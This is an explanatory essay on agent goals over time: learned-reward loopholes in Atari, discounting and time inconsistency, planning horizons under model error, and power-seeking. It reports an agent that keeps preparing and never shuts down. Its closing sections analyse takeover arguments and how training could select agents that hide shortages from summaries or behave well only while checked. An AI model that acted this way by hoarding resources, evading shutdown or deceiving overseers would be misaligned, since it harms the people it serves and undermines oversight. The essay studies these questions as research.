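Marklund and colleagues' main evidence for learned rewards comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the character must climb a ladder to reach a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign of conflation. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding,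 and sometimes jumped and missed. They attribute this to a separate error, a reward for almost catching him.

These cases support the first half of the argument better than the second. They show agents stuck at a valued but unrewarding point, as in the three-state example. But Ibarz and colleagues got most of their comparisons from a program that preferred whichever clip scored more points in the game, and the reward models behind these failures seem to have come from such runs. Such a program does not anticipate anything, so Theorem 2 cannot explain the result. Ibarz and colleagues attribute it to rewards that the model timed imprecisely. They also found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. When the annotator kept comparing clips during training, new labels could correct the loopholes.

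Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human annotators are closer to what Theorem 2 describes. They told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip of under two seconds, but the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart.

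Marklund and colleagues' other examples are hypothetical. In one, a therapy program treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If the program learns its reward from therapists' choices between transcripts, it may learn to treat the short abstentions as rewarding in themselves. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the program could keep a patient at one-minute exercises indefinitely. Its provider would presumably notice and correct that behaviour, but the program might then pursue another intermediate step.

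The paper also applies the idea to shutdown. The familiar worry is that an agent will avoid being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal. Here the agent's task is to shut itself down, and the proxy rewards each step towards doing so, such as saving its files or closing its connections. The agent can get no more reward after shutting down, so it may keep preparing and never shut down.

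## Why an agent may abandon its own plan as time passes

Even with a flawless reward, the purchasing agent could put off signing a contract forever because of how it weighs delay. On Monday its best plan may be to sign on Tuesday, but on Tuesday, with no news from any supplier, its best plan may be to sign on Wednesday. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, meaning that its plan stops being the best by its own standard as time passes, even though it has learned nothing new.

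### A choice that reverses

The usual illustration is a choice between $100 on one day and $110 the day after. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but want the $100 when the same choice comes up 30 days later. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern. It gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means less patience. With κ = 0.2, the two options have these values:

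| First payment | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 |
| In 30 days | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 |

The agent takes the $100 today, but when the same two options are moved 30 days into the future, it plans to wait for the later payment. It keeps to that plan for 25 days, until the first payment is five days away. At that point it values both options at 50, and from then on it prefers the $100. An extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by 17 per cent if the day starts now, but by less than 3 per cent if it starts in 30 days. Under geometric discounting, which applies a fixed factor γ per day, the percentage reduction is the same whenever the extra day starts.

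A trader could profit from this agent. Suppose the agent is due to receive $100 on day 30. Today it would pay up to 99 cents to exchange that for $110 on day 31, and on day 30 it would pay up to $8.33 to reverse the exchange. It would then have its original $100, but could have paid the trader more than $9 in fees.

### A reward that the agent never collects

Lattimore and Hutter also describe an agent that does far worse. At each step it can collect a one-time reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. The agent has a constant horizon of two steps, so it gives full weight to the present step and the next, and none to later ones. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always intends to collect at the next step but never does, so it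 earns nothing.

An agent with γ = 0.9 compares discounted rewards of 0.5 at step 1, 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 at step 2, 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.608 at step 3 and 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583 at step 4. It plans to collect at step 3 and follows that plan.

The two-step agent fails because its planning window moves forward as time passes. If the hospital's agent counts every cost up to day 200, its window always ends on the same date and it keeps to its plans. If it instead plans each morning for the next 30 days, it could indefinitely put off buying from a supplier whose terms improve a little every day. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and seldom get into serious trouble, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. Purchasing, however, might reward it. The problem also matters to designers who keep an agent's horizon short as a safeguard.

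### Which weights keep a plan stable

Write d_t^k for the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward at time t. Lattimore and Hutter's characterisation theorem says that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

d_t^k = α_k × d_t^1 for all t ≥ k

If all the weights grow or shrink by the same positive factor as time passes, the value of every plan changes by that factor too, so the best plan stays best. But if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, the agent will rank some pair of rewards on those dates differently before and after the change. The $100 and $110 are such a pair. Seen from day 0, day 31 has 97 per cent of the weight of day 30, but seen from day 30 it has only 83 per cent.

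Most discount functions depend only on the length of the delay. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n days away. A day later, a reward that was n + 1 days away is n days away, so consistency requires w(n) = α × w(n + 1), with the same α for every n. Each extra day of delay therefore multiplies the weight by 1/α, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) derived this result in continuous time.

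Geometric discounting keeps plans stable only if γ stays the same. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.95, the 110 is worth 104.5 at step 3, so the agent plans to wait. If γ drops to 0.75 after one step, the 110 is worth only 82.5 and the agent changes its plan. A vendor could cause the same reversal by replacing the hospital's agent halfway through with a version trained at a lower γ, even though each version would be consistent by itself.

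Real computers round their numbers, so exact proportionality is too much to expect. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem limits the harm from small deviations. They define the distance D between the weights at two times as the sum of the absolute differences over all dates from the later of the two onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from the agent's later changes of mind, judged by its weights at the start, is at most

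ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

where t is the first time at which the original plan has an expected value of no more than ε still to come. Rounding errors make these distances tiny, so they do little damage.

The theorem also shows when a moving window is safe. Take an agent with γ = 0.9 that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of days. If it looks 60 days ahead, the bound is about 0.04, out of a possible total of nearly 10. If it looks only 10 days ahead, the bound is about 4.5 out of a possible 6.5, which guarantees very little.

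The bound also grows with the number of steps. If the distance between the weights at any two times is 0.01, the bound over 200 days is 2, equal to two days of perfect reward. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss comes close to the bound, so small inconsistencies can add up over a long run.

### Naive, sophisticated and precommitting agents

An agent's losses also depend on whether it knows that it will change its mind. A naive agent makes the plan that looks best now and assumes it will stick to that plan. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) attributes two alternatives to Strotz. A precommitting agent chooses a plan at the start and binds itself to it. A sophisticated agent cannot or will not bind itself, so it looks for the best plan that its later selves will carry out.

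An example from Lattimore and Hutter separates the three. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and finish, or take 1 at step 2 and then 3 at step 3. At first it weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, so finishing at step 1 is worth 8, finishing at step 2 is worth 5, and finishing at step 3 is worth 9. At step 2, however, it will weight steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1, so taking the 3 immediately will be worth 9 and continuing only 6.

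| Agent | What it does | Value by its first weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continues, expecting 1, 1, 3, but takes the 3 at step 2 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 4 at once | 8 |
| Precommitting | Binds itself to 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

The precommitting agent gets the best result as judged by its initial weights, but Lesmana and Pun warn that events may differ from what it expected when it made the plan, especially over a long horizon. For example, a hospital whose agent had bound itself in March to one supplier would regret it if the supplier went bankrupt in June.

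Sophistication has problems too. The agent must know exactly how its weights will change, and its later selves might accept any of several plans. In the game with the rising reward, a two-step agent could collect at the first odd-numbered step or at the first even-numbered one. Either plan is stable, because each self waits if it expects the next one to collect and collects if it expects the next one to wait. The first plan earns 1/2 and the second 2/3. Finding a stable plan can also be extremely slow. Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-hard when γ varies over time, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Such methods exist when γ is constant.

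Precommitment does not require much intelligence. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes experiments in which pigeons chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one, and could switch while they waited. Pecking a third key removed the chance to switch. Many of the birds that kept abandoning the larger portion eventually learned to peck that key and wait. A purchasing agent with the same weakness might place an order that it cannot cancel, but then its manager could not cancel it either.

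Designers who want hyperbolic discounting can avoid the conflict by weighting each reward by its time since the start of the run. The agent's plan then stays consistent whatever the shape of the curve, by the characterisation theorem, but the agent has to know how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues built such an agent, and it outperformed an earlier hyperbolic design whose policy ignored elapsed time, in a simple environment and on Atari games.

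### When a change of mind is learning

All these agents change their plans without learning anything. In a real run, an agent learns something every day, even if it learns only that nobody has switched it off.

Let the hazard rate λ be the chance per day that something ends the run or cancels a promised reward. If λ is constant and known, a reward t days away arrives with probability e^(−λt), so the agent should discount it geometrically, with γ = e^(−λ). Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what happens when the agent does not know λ. Suppose its prior belief is an exponential distribution with mean m. The weight of a reward is then the average of e^(−λt) over that belief:

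∫ (1/m) e^(−λ/m) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + mt), with λ running from 0 to infinity

With m = 0.2 per day, this is the hyperbolic curve from the $100 and $110 example. The curve flattens because a distant reward is likely to arrive only if the hazard rate is low, in which case one more day adds little risk.

On day 0, this agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but it plans to wait for the $110 when offered the same choice on day 30. If it survives to day 30, it lowers its estimate of the hazard rate, because a high rate would probably have ended the run by then. By Bayes' rule, the expected rate after s days is m/(1 + ms), which at day 30 is 0.2/7, or about 0.029. The $110 due the next day is then worth 110/1.029, or about $107, which is more than $100, so the agent waits as it had planned.

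Seen from day s, the weight of day s + u is (1 + ms)/(1 + m(s + u)), which is its original weight multiplied by 1 + ms. This factor is the same for every day, as the characterisation theorem requires. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that, whatever the pattern of hazards, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its preference for sooner over later, apart from any risk, is geometric.

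On day 0 the agent took $100 rather than wait a day for $110, and on day 30 it chose to wait. Its goal and its attitude to delay were the same on both days, though a manager might think that the agent had changed. An agent would be inconsistent if it failed to learn from its survival. For example, a language model agent that started each morning with no record of the days before might still expect a hazard rate of 0.2 on day 30 and take the $100.

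Halevy observes that all the experiments on human impatience he knew of took place at a single point in time. People who prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, may doubt that the experimenter will pay, and might keep to their plan if somebody came back a month later with the money. Dasgupta and Maskin object that such doubt cannot explain the cases in which people do give in. They cite Strotz's example of people who save for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday. Sozou's model predicts that these people would keep to their plan, because surviving should make them more patient.

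Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the purchasing agent can pursue one of two rebates, 100 euros due on day 10 or 120 euros due on day 15. Either may come early, with a 5 per cent chance for each day before it is due, and the offer has about a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each day. At the start, the larger rebate is worth about 53 euros and the smaller about 50, so the agent pursues the larger. If neither has come by day 9, the larger is worth about 79 euros and the smaller about 91, so the agent should switch. Much of the larger rebate's initial value came from the chance that it would arrive early, and that chance has shrunk.

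This agent abandons its plan because it has learned something, and it would not have wanted to bind itself in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned such switching into an urge, and that this urge misleads pigeons in laboratories where food never comes early. Training could plausibly give an artificial agent a similar habit. An observer who sees only the switch cannot tell whether impatience, learning or a changed goal caused it, which is one reason it is hard to infer goals from behaviour.

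### What language models choose

Researchers have asked language models the same kind of question about money, with conflicting results on whether the models discount in any orderly way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, and estimated how large the later sum had to be at each delay for a model to value the two equally. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbola closely, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. However, the main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

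*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 later. A model that discounts in an orderly way should wait more often when the extra money increases or the delay shrinks. Most of the models did not, including several that reason before answering. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount later, think the decision through, and explain it. With a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet required a lower interest rate to wait than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and chose more consistently. Newer models may therefore discount in a more orderly way, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

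*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using a formula in which a reward now has weight 1 and a reward t periods away has weight β × δᵗ. A β below 1 means that immediate rewards get extra weight. The models' values of β and δ clustered at the patient end. For o3-mini, two GPT-4 models and DeepSeek, δ was greater than 1, so a reward became more valuable the longer it was postponed. An agent that acted on such weights would never collect a reward that it could postpone, but it seems more likely that the models' questionnaire answers didn't reflect any stable weighting of rewards over time.

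In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model named the question at which it would switch to the delayed reward. When asked how it had reached this answer, it replied that it had simulated a typical human pattern and had no preferences of its own. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but imitation would explain a human-like hyperbolic discount curve as well as a real preference would.

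The best reason to think that the answers reflect something more general comes from an experiment that changed a model's internal activity. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) used pairs of short-term and long-term answers to find a direction in that activity, then steered the model along it while a user asked whether to take a sum now or a larger one later. Each condition had 768 answers, one for each combination of 8 ratios between the sums, 12 delays and 8 scales of money. The paper reports that the steering also worked on these questions, although none of them was used to find the direction.

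Even so, such answers are a poor guide to what an agent would do over 200 days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices between two rewards because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. This makes the measurement cleaner, but a purchasing agent's conduct depends heavily on its planning. Several of the prompts also ask for advice to a user, who may have reasons to want the money now. As in the human experiments that Halevy describes, questions asked in one sitting cannot distinguish impatience from doubt that the promised reward will arrive.

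A more direct test would record on day 0 which of the payments on days 30 and 31 an agent plans to take, let the agent work for a month, and then offer it the $100. Under Sozou's model, surviving the month gives the agent information that should make it more willing to wait. If the agent had planned to wait but took the $100, what it learned from surviving could not be the reason.

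## Planning far ahead on an imperfect forecast

Suppose the purchasing agent has a correct reward and a constant discount factor of 0.99, so it keeps to its plans. For two months it holds 3,000 bags of saline, enough for 30 days. Then two deliveries arrive late, and it raises the stock to 11,200 bags. Its goal is the same, but its forecast now includes a 20 per cent chance that supply interruptions will last about two months instead of one week. If the forecast is wrong, the hospital has bought thousands of bags it did not need, and a hospital nearby may have none.

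An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would barely react to the same suspicion. The further ahead an agent looks, the more its actions depend on the distant part of its forecast, which is usually the least reliable.

### How small errors grow

A world model usually predicts one step at a time. To look 30 days ahead, the agent uses its prediction for tomorrow as the starting point for predicting the day after, and so on, so each prediction inherits the errors of the ones before it. Suppose the price of saline is rising by 0.5 per cent a day and the agent's model has it rising by 0.3 per cent. The forecast is 2 per cent too low after 10 days, which hardly matters, but 33 per cent too low after 200 days.

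Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a general limit on this growth. The error in the value of any policy is at most the largest one-step error, measured in value, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The one-step error can itself grow with the horizon, because a wrong prediction about tomorrow also changes everything the agent expects afterwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next state, a single step can distort the value by up to 0.01/(1 − γ), and all the steps together by up to about

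0.01/(1 − γ)²

The limit is 1 point out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, but it rises to 100 points out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, where it no longer guarantees anything. These are worst cases, and errors in different directions often cancel.

### Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

Estimates that are right on average can still mislead an agent, because choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours plans the agent has overrated. Suppose each of 20 suppliers would save the hospital exactly 100 euros a month, and the agent's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 euros. The agent picks the supplier with the highest estimate, which is the one it overrated most. That estimate will be about 119 euros, but the hospital will save only 100. With 1,000 suppliers, the highest estimate would be about 132 euros.

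Looking further ahead gives the agent more plans to choose from. With three possible orders a day, there are 243 plans for five days and 59,049 for ten. Many of these overlap, so their errors are not independent, but the agent still has more chances to find a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data.

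At the hospital, this mistake could make the agent seem to prefer new suppliers. One supplier has made 200 deliveries, 97 per cent of them on time, and competes with ten new suppliers that have made two each. If the new suppliers' true on-time rate is 90 per cent, each has an 81 per cent chance of a perfect record so far. An agent that takes those records at face value will almost certainly choose a new supplier over the better old one, and a manager could easily mistake this forecasting error for a misaligned goal.

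### How far ahead the agent should plan

One remedy is to plan with a shorter horizon than the one by which people will judge the results. Jiang and colleagues separate the two. The evaluation discount factor γₑ belongs to the task, while the planning discount factor γ, no larger than γₑ, is a setting of the agent. Planning loss is the value that the agent gives up, from the worst starting state, by following the policy that looks best in its model at γ instead of the truly best policy. Both policies are scored in the real environment at γₑ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

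(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) × R + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has observed the result of each action in each state.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards. If H is the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and Hₑ is the evaluation horizon, this term simplifies to (Hₑ − H) × R. Each step added to the planning horizon lowers it by R, and it is zero when the two horizons are equal.

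The second term is the loss from relying on an imperfect model. It grows with the square of H and shrinks as data accumulate. It also contains |Π|, the number of policies that could be best at this γ under some set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is normally only one such policy, taking the highest immediate reward in every state, so errors in the model don't change what the agent does. As γ approaches 1, the number rises to at least |A| to the power |S| − 2. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A short horizon therefore leaves fewer policies that the agent might choose because the model overrates them.

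If we simplify by counting all 1,024 policies at every γ and write c for the square root, the bound becomes R × (Hₑ − H + 2cH²), which is lowest at H = 1/(4c). Since c shrinks with the square root of n, a hundred times as much data justifies a planning horizon ten times as long. With R = 1, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Observations per state and action | Best planning horizon | Cost of ignoring later rewards | Cost of trusting the model |
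|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 steps | 90 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 30 steps | 70 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 steps | 4 | 48 |

No policy can lose more than 100 here, so a guarantee of losing at most 95 is almost useless. The shape of the bound is still useful, but experiments are needed to find the best horizon.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions. For each environment, they built 1,000 models from each amount of data, which was 5, 10, 20 or 50 short records of random behaviour. They then planned with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 0.99 and scored the resulting policies at 0.99. As γ rose, the loss typically fell and then increased. The best γ grew with the amount of data in almost all the environments, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 even with 50 records. In a related test, raising γ kept improving the policies' scores in the agent's own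 model, while their real performance peaked and then declined. An agent that checks its plan only against its own model would therefore choose too long a horizon.

A second experiment used a planner that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator, so its only errors came from taking too few samples. In a benchmark in which a robot collects rocks, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the result for random environments. They found that the bound has a minimum at an intermediate γ only for a fairly narrow range of sample sizes, but the measured losses show the pattern much more robustly. They also reduced overfitting without changing γ, for example by having the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to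 tailor a plan to the model's mistakes.

The hospital could choose γ by planning on part of its records and testing the plans on a model built from the rest. In the random environments, this method came close to the best constant γ for every amount of data. Records from twenty other hospitals might also let the purchasing agent plan further ahead. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) starts the model for each new task from the average of earlier, similar tasks, and shows that good prior knowledge justifies a longer horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates around it, so the agent could plan months ahead for gloves and only days ahead for a drug with an erratic supply.

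All this assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent collects data. If it changes, a large n makes the bound look tight although many of the observations are out of date. Hidden states add to the difficulty. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may be especially helpful when the agent sees only part of the state, as the purchasing agent does with its ward cupboards.

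A hospital that shortens its agent's horizon to protect itself from bad forecasts also gets an agent that neglects good ones. Even with a perfect model, the loss from shallow planning depends on the environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Raising γ gradually as the model improves seems a natural compromise, though Gan and colleagues showed that an agent whose discount factor changes can abandon its own plans.

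### Whether an unpredictable world limits long-term goals

If distant forecasts are poor, agents may gain little from pursuing long-term goals. Barak and Edelman used this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) to argue against the fear that AI systems with goals of their own will take control from humanity. They accept that such systems may become far better than people at many kinds of work, and that some may have long-term goals. But to take over, they argue, systems with long-term goals would have to be much more powerful than people assisted by AI systems that do short, checkable tasks, such as writing software or securing networks.

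Barak and Edelman doubt this because the advantage of skill shrinks as the horizon grows. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one over a few days, but for dates far enough ahead, neither does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, so an AI engineer would have a large advantage over a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one.

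Suppose the error in a price forecast starts at 1 per cent, doubles every five days, and makes the forecast useless at 64 per cent. The forecast is then useful for 30 days. An agent that halves the initial error gains five days, and one that cuts it to a thousandth gains only about 50. The horizon grows much more slowly here than under the bound of Jiang and colleagues, in which a hundred times the data gives ten times the horizon. Their bound assumes that the agent observes the present state exactly, while in a chaotic system even tiny errors in that observation grow exponentially.

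Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. In Swedish army tests, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of large companies scored only about 0.85, although they earned three times as much. If processing information well were the key to long-term strategy, Barak and Edelman argue, executives would come from the very top of the range. But companies select executives imperfectly, experience matters a great deal, and 0.85 is still well above average. The high pay could even mean that small differences in ability are worth a lot in that job. A commenter on the essay also points out that a system would need only one elaborate strategy that works, so it is not enough that most fail.

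Another objection is that an agent's goal can be right however unpredictable the future is. The manager can say that running out of saline is bad without knowing whether it will happen, and an agent that ranks outcomes correctly can act on the best information it has at each moment. Those who link unpredictability to misalignment reply that somebody still has to write the reward, and that in a financial market, for example, nobody knows which measurable quantities will matter. The objection seems right about the intended goal but not about many proxies. "Keep 30 days of stock" is a good proxy for "keep the wards supplied" only while interruptions last less than 30 days, so whoever writes that rule is relying on a forecast.

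Barak and Edelman's argument is more convincing for elaborate strategies, in which each move depends on predicting the responses to the previous one, than for simple strategies. An agent that cannot predict which emergency will come can still prepare for most of them by holding money and stock and putting off commitments.

### Why uncertainty favours stockpiles and open options

The jump from 3,000 to 11,200 bags follows from a short calculation. Assume that each day carries a 0.5 per cent chance that deliveries will stop for a while, that each day without saline costs 10,000 euros, and that another day's stock costs 50 euros to buy and nothing to store. The agent should keep adding stock until the next day's supply is worth only what it costs. Ignoring overlapping interruptions, this happens at S days of stock, where

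γ^S × P(an interruption lasts longer than S days) = 1 − γ

With exponentially distributed lengths, the agent's best stock depends on its beliefs and its discount factor as follows:

| Belief about the average interruption | Best stock at γ = 0.9 | Best stock at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9 days | 30 days |
| 17.6 days | 14 days | 69 days |
| 80% chance of 7 days, 20% chance of 60 days | 11 days | 112 days |

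The last two rows have the same expected interruption length, so the difference between them comes only from the uncertainty. The uncertainty adds 43 days of stock for the far-sighted agent and slightly reduces the stock for the short-sighted one. A very large stock is useful only in a very long interruption, and only an agent with a long horizon gives such an event much weight.

The agent's reward in this example correctly reflects the hospital's own costs but leaves out the patients of other hospitals. That omission would do little harm at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 a small suspicion about the future makes the agent buy up saline that others need.

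Some researchers argue that this tendency is general, and that agents with very different goals will seek resources and freedom of action because these help with almost anything. Power in this sense is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and a goal that is useful for most other goals is called a convergent instrumental goal. Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best discounted return available after leaving it:

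POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. They prove that when an agent maximizes its average reward per step, which corresponds to γ approaching 1, heading for the larger set of possible end states is optimal under most reward functions. "Most" means that for any reward function that favours the smaller set, shuffling the rewards among the states produces at least as many functions that favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

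A supplier contract shows how the tendency depends on γ. The agent can sign at once with one supplier for ever, or buy day by day for 30 days and then sign for ever with any of nine others. Let an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal assign each of these arrangements a random daily reward between 0 and 1. The best of the nine then averages 0.9, and buying day by day averages 0.5. The chance that waiting is better is

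0.5 × (1 − γ³⁰) + 0.9 × γ³⁰

This comes to 52 per cent at γ = 0.9, 80 per cent at γ = 0.99, and 90 per cent as γ approaches 1. The short-sighted agent barely values the nine extra suppliers because it gives little weight to anything after the first month. The far-sighted agent will probably keep its options open regardless of its goal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) removes the discount factor. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome. At any point, an agent's power is the set of lotteries it can still bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney asks what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would choose. He assumes that the random process favours no outcome over another, rules out no goal in advance, and almost never produces an agent indifferent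 to everything.

If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to the agent. If the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose the first position and will take a risk to get it. For example, if the first position is worth 0.8 to the agent, the second 0.7, and a bad outcome 0.2, the agent will accept up to about a 17 per cent chance of the bad outcome to try for the first position.

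Tarsney's results partly support older claims about survival and information. An agent that keeps running can usually get the same result as being switched off by doing nothing, so survival only adds to its options. Free information also only adds options, because the agent can ignore it.

A more flexible definition of power gives a weaker result. Suppose one deal leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A second deal lets the agent choose between probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for the same outcomes. The second deal matches the first with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and adds another option. It seems to give more power, yet an agent prefers it exactly when it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and that preference is as likely as not.

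The saline stockpile does not fit the stronger definitions either, because money spent on saline can no longer buy gloves. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve such trade-offs, and that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goal. He concludes that the argument contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. To predict the stockpile, one would have to know that the hospital's reward includes a large penalty for shortages.

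*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many arguments move too quickly from claiming that power would help an agent achieve a goal to claiming that the agent will seek power. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. A purchasing agent that also cared about the neighbouring hospital would buy far fewer than 11,200 bags. This objection is persuasive for language model agents, which have absorbed many human norms, but much less so for an agent that maximizes a single formula.

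### Whether training produces long-term goals

These results matter most for agents that care about the distant future, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such agents. Barak and Edelman think that developers will train most powerful systems on short-term objectives, partly because long-term ones are hard to learn from. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent rewarded only at the end will receive its reward in about 37 per cent of 100-step attempts but only about 0.004 per cent of 1,000-step attempts.

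Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short-term objectives should by default pursue short-term objectives. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of human text. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few repetitions would be bad predictions, but each later one would be almost certain. A system optimizing its total score over a long text might do this despite the early losses, but GPT-3 does not. Barak and Edelman accept that training in short episodes could produce a long-term goal by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goal. They would therefore put more effort into powerful systems restricted to short horizons.

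Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. He agrees that faulty feedback could easily teach a model to deceive. But he says developers will train on runs of "a week or a month at most", not a year. The natural prediction is therefore a model that cheats to get a high score by the end of a week-long run. Seeking control of the world would make sense only for a goal with a much longer horizon.

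The example of the purchasing agent shows why this is plausible. If each training run lasts seven days, stock that the agent buys on day seven costs money and prevents no shortage before the run ends. Training therefore discourages such purchases, even when they would serve a long-term goal.

However, training can only discourage what the score picks up. Critics of Barak and Edelman describe how developers might lengthen an agent's horizon unintentionally. Suppose the agent learns to improve its weekly score by hiding shortages from the summary. A month later the hospital finds out, and the developers use those cases to train the agent against doing it again. The agent may learn to report honestly, or it may learn to avoid only deceptions that would be discovered within a month. If the developers repeat this whenever they discover a longer-lasting deception, the agent may learn to plan far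 ahead to avoid detection.

Selection among agents could have the same effect. If 5 per cent of a group of agents have long-term goals and behave well while people are checking, and each round of checks catches and removes half of the others, the long-term agents make up 63 per cent of the group after five rounds. Edelman responds to this line of criticism that some of the tampering would come to light and alarm the companies it harms, giving them a strong reason to fix the cause. The critics expect many companies to train away the visible symptom instead, because that is cheaper and most of the eventual harm would fall on others.

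One commenter challenged Shah by pointing to OpenAI's July 2026 statement that its long-running models may act for hours, days or even weeks, and asked whether training runs might already exceed a week. The statement concerns how long the models operate, which need not match how long they train. A more basic objection is that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. Shah concedes that no argument rules this out, but he does not expect it by default. The agent that kept collecting shields after its 25-step training runs shows that a habit from short runs can persist in longer ones, but such a habit is far from a long-term plan.

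Somebody can also give an agent a long-term goal directly. The hospital asked for 200 days without a shortage, and a language model agent can take that horizon from its instructions, however long its training runs were. Shah notes that most convergent instrumental goals are a good idea for well-aligned agents too, so a well-aligned agent could build a large stockpile while trying to do exactly what the hospital asked.

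## How the goal itself can change

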